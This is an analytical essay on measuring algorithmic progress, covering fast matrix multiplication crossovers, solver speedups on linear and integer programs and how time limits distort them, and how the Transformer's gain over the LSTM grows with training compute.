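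These results come from the laser method. It combines a very large number of copies of a small algebraic identity that Coppersmith and Winograd found, then shows that an ordinary matrix multiplication can be extracted from the result. The exponent describes the limit as the number of copies grows. For any given matrix the constant factors are enormous, and Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of the 1990 algorithm or of any successor.

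The computer scientist Richard Lipton calls such methods galactic algorithms. His 2010 blog post of that name defines them as algorithms with wonderful asymptotic behavior that nobody ever uses to compute anything. An extreme case is David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven's 2019 algorithm, which multiplies two n-digit whole numbers in O(n log n) steps. It uses a Fourier transform in 1,729 dimensions, and its proof covers only numbers of at least 2^(1729¹²) bits.

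Below its crossover size, a new algorithm has a gain of less than 1 and makes the user's program slower. The gain implied by a family's record exponent can therefore differ from the gain available to a user, and for matrix multiplication the difference is very large. At N = 16,384, going from N³ to N^2.371177 gives a gain of about 450 if constants are dropped, as they are in the survey. The best mixture of Strassen's method and the schoolbook method gives a gain of 3.3 when every operation is counted. Dayton and Baker measured a gain of 1.25 with their three-level variant.

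The latest record lowers the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Even if the constants were equal, this would speed up the multiplication of two matrices with a million rows by only 0.2%. The result is progress on an open theoretical question, and Dupont and colleagues present it as such.

### What AI search has changed

Part of that last improvement came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose and refine programs. AlphaEvolve had also produced a result in 2025 that looked closer to practical use. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, where two levels of Strassen's method need 49. (An earlier method with 47 works only in arithmetic modulo 2.) AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so it did not help with matrices of real numbers. Within weeks,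 *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a method that needs 48 multiplications and no complex numbers.

Applied recursively, 48 products give an exponent of 2.7925 instead of Strassen's 2.8074, but the leading constant is again larger. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version without complex numbers needed 315 additions and scalings besides the 48 products, for a leading constant of 10.84. The Strassen–Winograd method, a form of Strassen's with only 15 additions, has a constant of 6. With full recursion in both, the 48-product method would use fewer operations than Strassen–Winograd only above about 2 × 10¹⁷ rows.

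Dumas and colleagues cut the 315 additions to 204 and the constant to 7.375. That moves the crossover to roughly a million rows, where one matrix fills about nine terabytes. They also have versions that first convert the matrices into a representation that needs fewer additions. The best of these has a constant of 5.667, against 5 for Strassen–Winograd with the same kind of conversion, and the leading terms then cross at about 4,500 rows. This last figure is fragile because it leaves out the operations needed for the conversion, and because two methods whose exponents differ by 0.015 need almost the same number of operations over a huge range of sizes. A 1% change in either method's operation count roughly doubles or halves the crossover.

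Programmers don't use full recursion, so applying the 48-product formulas once, to large blocks, is the fairer test. Compared with the best 49-product version, which needs 156 additions, this saves one block product but needs 48 more block additions. By calculation, it uses fewer operations from N = 100, but the saving is at most one product in 49, or about 2%. The calculation also ignores memory traffic, which moved the crossover for a much larger saving from 44 to 500 on Huang and colleagues' Xeon.

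So far, the gains from AI search have been in operation counts. Dumas and colleagues reduce the count but do not claim a faster running time. The crossovers Dayton and Baker measured in 2026 are for programs built on Strassen's 1969 formulas.

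## Linear programming, integer programming and SAT solvers: gains that depend on the test problems

Schoolbook multiplication takes the same number of steps for any two matrices of the same size, but optimization problems of the same size can differ in difficulty. An optimization program, called a solver, can fail on a problem with 44 constraints and solve another with a million. Worst-case step counts, the basis of the 113-family survey, are a poor guide to how long either will take. Researchers therefore time solvers on collections of real problems from industry and science. The gain they measure still depends on size, but through the problems they choose and the time they allow each solver.

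### Three kinds of problem

Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, where the goal and the limits are all simple sums. Suppose a workshop earns $50 on a bench, which takes 6 hours and one can of paint, and $40 on a folding screen, which takes 4 hours and two cans. With 24 hours and 6 cans, the best plan is 3 benches and 1.5 screens, for $210. Most solvers use either the simplex method or a barrier method. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges of the set of possible plans. A barrier method moves through the inside of the set.

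In an integer program, some quantities must be whole numbers. The workshop's best whole-number plan is 4 benches and no screens, for $200, and rounding the linear program's 1.5 screens up or down would not find it. Solvers use a method called branch and bound. They solve the linear program first, then split it into one with at most 1 screen and one with at least 2, and keep splitting wherever a fraction remains. They abandon a branch once its linear program does no better than a whole-number plan they already have. Each linear program in the search is called a node, and a search can have millions of nodes.

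Solving a SAT (short for satisfiability) problem means determining whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)" is true when a and c are true and b is false. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuit designs, among other things.

The number of constraints is a poor guide to how hard an integer program is. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes a customer's model with 44 constraints and 51 variables on which branch and bound had made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million nodes. Bixby reduced the difficulty to a three-variable problem that branch and bound can never finish, although a simple rearrangement before the search solves it. Adding that rearrangement gives an infinite gain on such a model but none on models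 without this feature.

### Where the factor of 43,000 comes from

The best-known figure for algorithmic progress in this field comes from *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), the report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) whose general claim Sherry and Thompson set out to test. The report cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel's observation that a production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and linear programming algorithms of 1988, but took about one minute in 2003. It attributes this 43-million-fold speedup to faster processors (a factor of about 1,000) and better algorithms (a factor of about 43,000).

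The numbers match an experiment in the slides of Robert Bixby, a founder of the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi. In November 2002 he started the first version of CPLEX, from 1988, on a 2 GHz Pentium 4 computer to solve a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The run took 29.8 days. On the same type of computer, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, so the 2003 version was 43,500 times as fast as the first. The 82 years was almost certainly calculated from the first run, which would have taken about that long on a computer 1,000 times slower. Grötschel also acknowledges using Bixby's information and slides in a lecture on linear programming.

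The factor of 43,000 applies to one model, and the typical gain was much smaller. Lustig's *Progress in Linear and Integer Programming and Emergence of Constraint Programming* reports a test on 680 real linear programs by ILOG, the company that sold CPLEX at the time. For each model, ILOG divided the old solver's time by the new one's. It then took the geometric mean of the ratios (the 680th root of their product), which keeps a few huge ratios from dominating the average. By this measure, algorithms improved from 1988 to about 2002 by a factor of 960 with the simplex method alone and 2,360 with barrier methods included. The production-planning model's gain was about 18 times the larger of these averages.

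According to Bixby's slides, the algorithm behind the 43,500-fold gain was Dantzig's original 1947 primal simplex method. The gain seems to have come from better ways of carrying out this method, so a survey of asymptotic complexity would not have counted it.

### Larger models, larger gains

Model size partly explains why one model's speedup differs from the average. Bixby had already found a strong effect of size in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (2002), which covers the years up to 2001. According to the summary of his results in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022), linear programs ran 2.3 times faster on average in 2001 than in 1997, but those with more than 500,000 rows (constraints) ran over 20 times faster.

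Lustig gives a finer breakdown for one type of problem, planning military airlifts of patients. Planning over more time periods makes the model larger without changing its structure.

| Rows in the model | CPLEX 1.0, 1988 (seconds) | CPLEX 8.0, 2002 (seconds) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,953 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 16,558 | 208.9 | 2.6 | 80 |
| 49,944 | 15,892 | 39.1 | 406 |
| 83,060 | 122,196 | 114.6 | 1,066 |
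| 114,944 | 335,292 | 197.8 | 1,695 |

The new solver saved a fraction of a second on the smallest planning model and cut the solving time on the largest from nearly four days to just over three minutes. Lustig describes the growth in solving time as quadratic for the old solver and linear for the new one, but his own times rise more steeply. Between 50,000 and 115,000 rows, they grow roughly as the 3.7th power of the number of rows for the old solver and the 1.9th power for the new one. By either description, the speedup grows with model size as it would between two algorithms of different asymptotic complexity, although nobody derived it by counting steps.

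Integer programs have no such convenient measure of size, so researchers usually group them by how long the older solver took to solve them. Lustig compares CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, with version 8.0 on 651 models that could be solved to optimality.

| Models included | Number of models | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 651 | 12 |
| Old solver took over 1 second | 447 | 41 |
| Old solver took over 10 seconds | 362 | 87 |
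| Old solver took over 100 seconds | 281 | 171 |

Koch and colleagues cite a later comparison of the same two versions, in which the new version was on average 528 times faster on models that had taken the old one more than 27 hours.

Some of this increase comes from grouping models by how long the old solver took. When Koch and others tested the three main commercial solvers of around 2010, their average times were about the same, but one could be 1,000 times faster than another on individual models. On the models that were slowest for one solver, the other two would have looked much faster, although none was better overall. Similarly, the old solver's slowest runs include models on which it happened to be unusually slow, and any other solver would tend to be faster on those. Grouping the airlift models by rows avoids this problem, so the first table is better evidence that gains grow with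 size.

### What a time limit hides

A solver that has run for days may finish in the next minute or never, so every large test needs a time limit. When the old solver reaches the limit and the new one doesn't, we know only that the old solver needs longer than the limit, so the true gain is unknown. Statisticians call such data censored. Here is an invented example with five models, from smallest to largest, and a limit of 10,000 seconds.

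| Model | Old solver, no limit (seconds) | New solver (seconds) | True gain | Gain if the old time stops at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

The geometric mean of the true gains is 100. Dropping models 4 and 5 because the old solver failed on them lowers the mean to 10. Keeping them and recording the old solver's time as the 10,000-second limit gives 29. Capping also distorts how the gain changes with size. Once the old solver reaches the limit, the measured gain is the limit divided by the new solver's time, which shrinks as models get larger. From model 4 to model 5, the measured gain falls by half even though the true gain rises tenfold.

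Some testers count each failure at 10 or 100 times the limit to make up for this. In the example, the average is 72 with the 10-times penalty and 182 with the 100-times penalty, so the result can be too low or too high.

ILOG's test of 680 linear programs limited each model to four days. Under that limit, the 29.8-day run of the production-planning model would have stopped early, and the measured gain would have been at most about 5,800-fold instead of 43,500-fold.

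Two published figures for the gain on integer programs between CPLEX 1.2 (1991) and CPLEX 11.0 (2007) differ even more. Koch and colleagues cite a comparison by Andrea Lodi, who found an average 67.9-fold gain on 1,734 models. Bixby's slides give a 29,530-fold gain. On a test set of 1,852 models with a limit of 30,000 seconds, the 1991 version solved 15% and the 2007 version 67.1%. Most of Lodi's ratios therefore presumably use the time limit in place of the time the old solver would have needed. Bixby compared each version with the next and multiplied the gains. Neighboring versions fail on many of the same models, so the time limit reduces the measured gain less at each step, but the product need not equal the gain on any set of models.

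Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, use Bixby's series as a comparison for AI. They calculate that integer programming solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, and they caution that Bixby, as head of Gurobi, had an incentive to show large gains. They also describe the measure as the total time spent on all the models, with failures recorded at 30,000 seconds. That description can't be right, because a third of the models were still unsolved in 2007, so the total could have fallen by a factor of about three at most since 1991.

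### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues handled censoring more carefully. They ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer and compared the fastest solver from each period on each model. They calculated gains only for models that solvers from both periods could solve within 24 hours. The average gain was about 9 on the 56 of 60 linear programs that qualified, and about 50 on the 105 of 339 integer programs that did. To estimate the hardware gain, they ran old solver code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern computer, which was about 20 times faster. The combined gain from hardware and solvers is therefore about 180 for linear programs and 1,000 for integer programs.

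They attribute the factors of 9 and 50 purely to algorithms. But the new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while most of the old ones used one, so part of both factors comes from parallel hardware.

Speedups on individual integer programs, including the gains from faster hardware, varied widely. The solution time for the model mas76 fell from 198 seconds to 3.5, a 57-fold speedup. The time for bell5 fell from 411 seconds to 0.03, a 13,700-fold speedup, because the new solver needed 915 nodes instead of 687,056.

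The unsolved models are a separate result. Of the 240 integer programs in the benchmark collection MIPLIB 2017, 149 defeated every old solver for a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues refuse to turn this into a speedup and show what would happen if they did. These are the gains for the whole collection under different rules:

| Time limit | Failures counted at the limit | At 10 times the limit | At 100 times the limit |
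|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The solvers and models are the same throughout the table. The gains in the first column are underestimates, because the old solvers would have needed longer than the limit, and the other columns use assumed times. Koch and colleagues also reject the simple ratio of one day to 104 seconds, about 830, as misleading, but it is still a useful minimum for those 149 models. It is more than 16 times the headline factor of 50.

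Other choices push the measured gain up. Koch and colleagues left out models that even the new solvers could not solve in six hours, along with most that were too quick to time. They also point out that companies had spent years tuning their solvers on the MIPLIB collections. The factor of 50 is a fair estimate for models that were within reach in 2001, but not for the harder ones that people solve now.

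The comparison is simpler for linear programs, because the old solvers finished every test model that the new ones could, given enough time and memory. Memory was often the main obstacle. The largest linear program that Bixby's computer could hold in 1999 had a million rows. In 2008 researchers published one with almost 20 million, which no solver could handle at first. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days, and about a decade later a much larger computer solved the same problem in 16.5 hours.

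As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs). That has changed for linear programs, with solvers such as *cuPDLPx* (2025), whose method was adapted to run on GPUs. A test like the one with the Pentium III will be harder to repeat, because old solvers can't run on GPUs and the new methods gain much of their speed from them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain for integer programs since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. That range includes both the figure of 1,000 and the much larger ones that come from counting failures.

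### Swapping solvers and computers

Bixby estimates that a 1991 computer running 2015 software would solve an integer program about 400 times faster than a 2015 computer running 1991 software.

In 2020, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared old and new SAT solvers on old and new hardware, using old computers they had restored. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. That suggests algorithms and hardware contributed about equally.

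This result is a count of solved problems, so it depends on the problem set and the time limit. Suppose the new computer is 20 times faster and the limit is one hour. An hour on the new computer then gives the old solver the equivalent of 20 hours on the old one. If the set has many problems that the old solver could finish in 1 to 20 hours on the old computer, hardware will look important. If it has many that would take the old solver years, the faster computer hardly helps, and only a better algorithm can solve them. A set of very easy problems produces a tie whatever the true gains are. Memory also matters, because a problem that doesn't fit in a 1999 computer's memory counts against the new solver even if its algorithm is better.

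Koch and colleagues' data suggest that the same swap would heavily favor algorithms in integer programming. Raising the time limit from 2 hours to 24 let the old solvers solve only 14 more models. Of the 149 models they could not solve in 24 hours on the fast computer, the new solvers solved 147 in under an hour each. On a computer 20 times slower but otherwise the same, the new solvers would take less than 20 hours for each of those 147. This calculation somewhat overstates the new solvers' advantage because it assumes that the slow computer has eight cores.

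The measured gains also depend on when the test problems were collected. Koch and colleagues note that people tend to formulate problems in ways that current solvers can handle, so a 2017 benchmark contains many models that would have been hopeless to solve in 2001. A 2001 collection would have fewer of them, and hardware would probably account for a larger share of the gain.

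## From LSTMs to Transformers: a gain that grows with training compute

Around 2017 and 2018, the Transformer replaced the LSTM as the leading type of neural network for text. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both and found that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM rises with training compute, much as the gain from better linear programming solvers grew with the size of the airlift models. The gain is about 8 for their small models, and their fitted scaling laws put it in the hundreds or thousands at the training budgets of 2023. These larger figures depend on a long extrapolation and on which network's budget the calculation holds fixed.

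### How the two networks read a text

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory, a list of numbers whose length is the same for any text. After each token, three learned functions called gates determine how much of the memory to erase, how much of the new token to add, and how much of the result to use in predicting the next token.

A Transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token so far. Each layer has a step called attention, which scores each earlier token for its relevance to the current one and averages the tokens' contents, weighted by the scores.

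If a text begins "The keys to the old cabinet by the window", the next word should be "are", not "is". An LSTM has to preserve the fact that "keys" is plural through seven more words, two of which are singular nouns. A Transformer can give "keys" a high score and use it directly.

In attention, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, while an LSTM's work grows only in proportion to the length. But an LSTM must finish one token before starting the next, whereas a Transformer in training can process all the tokens of a text at once, which suits the parallel design of GPUs. Compute-equivalent gains are measured in operations rather than hours, so they leave out this advantage of the Transformer.

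### Training both networks at small scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained on C4, a public collection of web text, cut into sequences of 128 tokens. Their Transformers ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and grew from 2 layers to 16 as they became wider. Their LSTMs ranged from 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and had one layer, because a second layer gave worse results at the sizes they tried. The main Transformer, which they call modern, has today's standard components. They also trained an early Transformer with 2017-style components to check whether later refinements had changed the slope.

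Each model was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation. Each run traces a curve, with loss falling as compute accumulates. The scaling law describes the frontier, which is the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute. The long runs ensure that every model reaches its most efficient point. Training past that point doesn't affect the frontier, because larger models then reach a lower loss with the same compute.

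The comparison is only fair if both networks have a good learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Because the best rate depends on model size, the researchers ran short trials of each architecture at 11 widths, with eight learning rates at each width, using 5% of the recommended number of tokens. They fitted a parabola to the results at each width to find the best rate, then fitted a formula to predict the best rate from model size.

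Finally, they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the frontier points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward. When they also fitted the irreducible loss, it was close to 1.9 for all three networks.

| Network | Coefficient A | Scaling exponent γ | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 0.999 |
| Early Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 0.998 |
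| LSTM, one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 | 0.980 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so most of the change in slope came with the switch of architecture, not with later refinements. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

These are weak models. At a reducible loss of 3.4, which is a total loss of 5.3, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200. At a reducible loss of 2.5, the probability is about 1 in 80.

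Both gains are distances between the fitted lines. The individual training curves give a gain of 5.9 at the first threshold, instead of 7.9. The gain at the second threshold may involve some extrapolation. By the fitted law, the LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷, counting six operations per parameter per token. The Transformer needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach the same loss, well within the range of its training runs.

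### Deriving the gain function

The two fitted laws give the gain at any scale. The gains below are calculated from the rounded coefficients in the table, so they differ somewhat from the published gains. At the thresholds of 3.4 and 2.5, for example, the rounded coefficients give gains of 6.8 and 25 instead of 7.9 and 29.

Let C(L) be the LSTM's compute and C(T) the modern Transformer's. The two networks have the same loss when their reducible losses are equal:

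39.7 × C(L)^−0.067 = 86.2 × C(T)^−0.093

Rearranging gives

C(T)^0.093 = 2.171 × C(L)^0.067

Raising both sides to the power 1/0.093 gives the Transformer's compute:

C(T) = 4,175 × C(L)^0.7204

The gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the Transformer's:

gain = C(L) / C(T) = C(L)^0.2796 / 4,175

Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's training compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. The exponent 0.2796 is 1 − 0.067/0.093, from the general formula for two scaling laws with different slopes.

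The Transformer's law has a larger coefficient and a steeper slope, just as Strassen's matrix multiplication has a larger leading constant and a lower exponent than the schoolbook method. It therefore also has a crossover, at about 9 × 10¹² FLOP, where the gain equals 1. Below that, by the formula, the LSTM is better. The crossover has no practical importance, because it is more than a thousand times smaller than the smallest budget in the fit, and a network trained with so little compute would be useless.

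### Whose budget is fixed

Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the training compute of a leading model in 2023. With that much compute, the LSTM would reach a reducible loss of about 1.31. The modern Transformer reaches the same loss with about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the gain is about 365-fold.

If the Transformer gets the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead, its reducible loss falls to about 0.76. The LSTM would need about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 0.76, so the gain is about 3,600. Solving the same equation for the LSTM's compute gives the formula for this case:

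gain = C(T)^0.3881 / 106,000

| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if this is the LSTM's budget | Gain if this is the modern Transformer's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁷ | 14 | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 49 | 220 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 365 | 3,600 |
| 2 × 10²³ | 780 | 10,400 |

Both columns describe the same two networks and use the same fits, but the gap between them grows from a factor of 2 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to a factor of 10 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. As in the sorting example, the left column gives the gain on the job the old method could have done with the budget, and the right column gives the gain on the larger job the new method does with it.

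Gundlach and colleagues formally define the gain with the older method's compute fixed, as in the left column, but they seem to fix the newer method's compute in their published totals. They estimate a gain of 352 from the LSTM to a Transformer trained under an older rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, and a further 3.7 from correcting that rule. The product, about 1,300, should match the gain from the LSTM to the early Transformer. The rounded fits put that gain at 230 if the LSTM's budget is fixed at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and at 1,400 if the Transformer's budget is fixed at that amount.

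Their 2017 figure, a Transformer gain of about 77 at that year's compute levels, fits the same pattern. They assume the compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, which, counting back from 2023, puts a 2017 model at about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that scale, the early Transformer's gain is 29 if the LSTM's budget is held fixed and 87 if the Transformer's is.

The choice of which model's budget to hold fixed matters when comparing estimates from different researchers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 20 to 50 for the same transition at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and describe their own figure as slightly larger. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the modern Transformer's gain is 49 if the LSTM's budget is fixed, which is near the top of that range. If the Transformer's budget is fixed, the gain is 220, which is far above the range.

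The year chosen for the calculation also affects the result. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the work, extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the frontier of 2025, in a summary of the first version. It attributed 91% of the total gain to the two scale-dependent changes, the switch to Transformers and the corrected division of compute. The current version stops at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where the share is 88%, measured on a logarithmic scale. The higher budget raises the Transformer's gain from 3,600 to 10,400 in the right column, although neither network has changed. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, calls this "milking ever more advantage" from a switch that happened once.

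### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The largest runs in the experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about five orders of magnitude beyond them. The LSTM's scaling law was fitted only to points above 10¹⁶ FLOP, and these end at about 10¹⁷ if we count six operations per parameter per token. Applying the law at the larger budget therefore means extrapolating from one order of magnitude of data across five more.

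The statistical uncertainty in the fits is small, with a published margin of ±0.001 for the LSTM's exponent. If the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP is held fixed, an error of that size could move the 3,600 estimate as low as 2,600 or as high as 5,000. The true margin is probably wider, because neighboring points on a single training curve are not independent measurements. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from the choice of training settings, the irreducible loss and the data.

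They therefore tested gaps between the two exponents that were 25% narrower and 25% wider. With the Transformer's exponent unchanged, this means an LSTM exponent of about 0.0735 for the narrower gap and 0.0605 for the wider one. Their total gain from all innovations up to 2023, including the smaller gains from other changes, is 3,360. It falls to 485 with the narrower gap and rises to 35,860 with the wider one.

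This test keeps the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and tilts the line around that point. Another version keeps the coefficient A fixed instead, and the total then ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. A is the loss that the formula predicts for a single FLOP, so this version tilts the line around a point 16 orders of magnitude below the experiments. With A = 39.7 and an exponent of 0.0735, the LSTM's reducible loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP would be 2.65, lower than the Transformer's 2.80. The experiments contradict this, because the LSTM's fitted loss there is 3.36. The range from 485 to 35,860 is therefore more realistic, although the exponents may be off by more than 25%.

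If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be about 7 at every scale, as it is at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Any gain beyond that comes from the difference between the exponents. Varying the assumed irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 changes the total gain much less than varying that difference does.

The power law is also an assumption. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of how error falls as training data grow, observes that most studies of neural networks report power laws without statistical tests or comparisons with other formulas. It concludes that a power law is no more than a good candidate. If the LSTM's curve flattened above 10¹⁷ FLOP, the gain would be larger than the fits imply, and it would be undefined for any error below the level where the curve flattened.

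Exponents also vary between studies of the same architecture. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer. Studies they cite found 0.092 to 0.106 with a similar setup, and 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The difference between 0.093 and 0.154 is more than twice the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents, so it would make no sense to compare the LSTM's exponent from one study with the Transformer's from another.

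### Was the LSTM at its best?

Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. As a precedent, they mention that SGD, a simple training method, long seemed inherently worse for Transformers than the more elaborate Adam, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

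Some of the tuning clearly helped the LSTM. LSTMs are usually trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to stop it memorizing a small data set. With plenty of web text, dropout only does harm, and removing it lowered the total loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings may have held the LSTM back. Training passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, although each sequence had 128, and this limits how well an LSTM can learn to remember over longer distances. The learning rate that is best for 5% of a run also may not be best for the full run.

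The LSTM's single layer is a more serious concern for the extrapolation. Both networks have a table that holds a list of numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In the largest LSTM, which has 384 numbers per token, this table accounts for about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving only 1.2 million for the recurrent layer, the part that reads the text. In the largest Transformer, the table accounts for less than half of the parameters.

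One layer worked best at the sizes tested, but the extrapolation assumes one layer at every size. At 40 tokens per parameter, a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP corresponds to a network of about 7 billion parameters. A one-layer LSTM of that size would have about 27,000 units, each holding one number in the network's memory.

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), an Amazon study of speech, found that LSTMs worked best with one layer for every 256 units of width. By that rule, an LSTM with 7 billion parameters would have about 24 layers of roughly 6,000 units each. The rule comes from much smaller networks, so those exact numbers are unreliable, but the best large LSTM would probably have many layers. If so, the one-layer line overstates the Transformer's gain at large scale.

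The 128-token sequences may have the opposite effect. An LSTM's fixed-size memory limits it most in long texts, and sequences of about a hundred words hardly test this weakness. Longer sequences would also make attention require more computation, so they could either widen or narrow the gap.

### Earlier evidence on architecture and slope

Before the Transformer became dominant, the evidence suggested that architecture affects the level of the loss curve but not its slope. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models at Baidu to predict the next word, using between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word collection. They searched for the best model size at each amount of data. Two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks (another design that reads one word at a time) all had the same exponent in data size, 0.0656,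 to within 1%. The four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer ones, but they improved by the same proportion with more data.

They found the same in speech recognition, where a recurrent network and a network that combined recurrence with attention shared an exponent of 0.299. They concluded that researchers could compare architectures on small data sets and then scale up the winner. That works only if the slopes are equal. Gundlach and colleagues conclude the opposite from their results, because a method with a steeper slope may look unimpressive in small tests, or even worse than the old one, and researchers might then discard it.

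The two sets of results are compatible because the language models Hestness and colleagues tested were all recurrent, not Transformers. Their exponent also measures something different, since it relates loss to the amount of text instead of compute and does not subtract an irreducible loss.

The Baidu exponent can be roughly converted from text to compute for comparison. The best size for the Baidu models grew with the amount of text to the power 0.69. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, and the models read their text the same number of times at every size, then compute grew with the amount of text to the power 1.69. The exponent in compute is therefore 0.0656 / 1.69, or about 0.039. Without subtracting the irreducible loss, the LSTM of Gundlach and colleagues has a slope of about 0.043 near 10¹⁶ FLOP, and their Transformer has a slope of about 0.055. The two LSTM studies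 were eight years apart and used different texts and vocabularies, so their similar slopes are some evidence that the newer study did not badly mistrain its LSTMs.

There is also a theoretical argument, described in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022), that the slope comes from the data. Real data vary in far fewer independent ways than their format allows. If they vary in d independent ways, the error should fall roughly as the number of training examples to the power −1/d. This agrees with the small exponents that researchers measure, and with the finding that the exponent does not depend on network size once the network is large enough. But that finding does not imply that different network designs have the same exponent.

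Droppo and Elibol's speech study gave early evidence that Transformers scale better than LSTMs. They trained both on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next ten short slices of sound, with the loss measuring the prediction error. The irreducible loss was 0.306 for both designs, which supports the idea that it depends on the data and not on the network.

The slope was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer. Halving the reducible loss took 63.5 times as much compute for the LSTM and 33.7 times as much for the Transformer. LSTMs did better at small sizes, so the two curves did cross. The gap between the slopes was about as wide as in text, but both slopes were steeper, so the LSTM's was 15% below the Transformer's, compared with 28% in text. By the same formula, tenfold more compute multiplies the Transformer's gain by about 1.4 in speech and 1.9 in text, and five orders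 of magnitude more compute multiplies it by about 6 and 25. The speech result therefore supports the direction of the text result, but not its size.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared the Transformer with ten alternatives and variants, training more than 100 models of 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They did not include an LSTM. They fitted a line to performance against FLOP for each architecture, with these slopes (a higher value means better scaling):

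| Architecture | Slope, FLOP against pretraining performance |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.54 |
| Universal Transformer (reuses the same layers) | 0.50 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 0.44 |
| Lightweight convolution (combines only nearby tokens) | 0.32 |
| MLP-Mixer (fixed mixing pattern, no attention) | 0.32 |
| Performer (approximate attention, cost proportional to length) | 0.25 |

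The plain Transformer's loss fell more steeply with scale than that of any other design, though it wasn't always the lowest at a given size. The Evolved Transformer had a slightly lower loss at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). Performer, which was designed to reduce the computation needed for attention, hardly improved with scale. Going from the base to the large size lowered its loss by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the plain Transformer.

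These slopes differ from the scaling exponents in the other studies. Tay and colleagues counted the FLOP of a single pass through the network and trained every model for the same number of steps, so larger models did not get more data. They also did not subtract an irreducible loss. Their results are good evidence that the best architecture depends on scale, but can't confirm a gap of 0.026 between two exponents.

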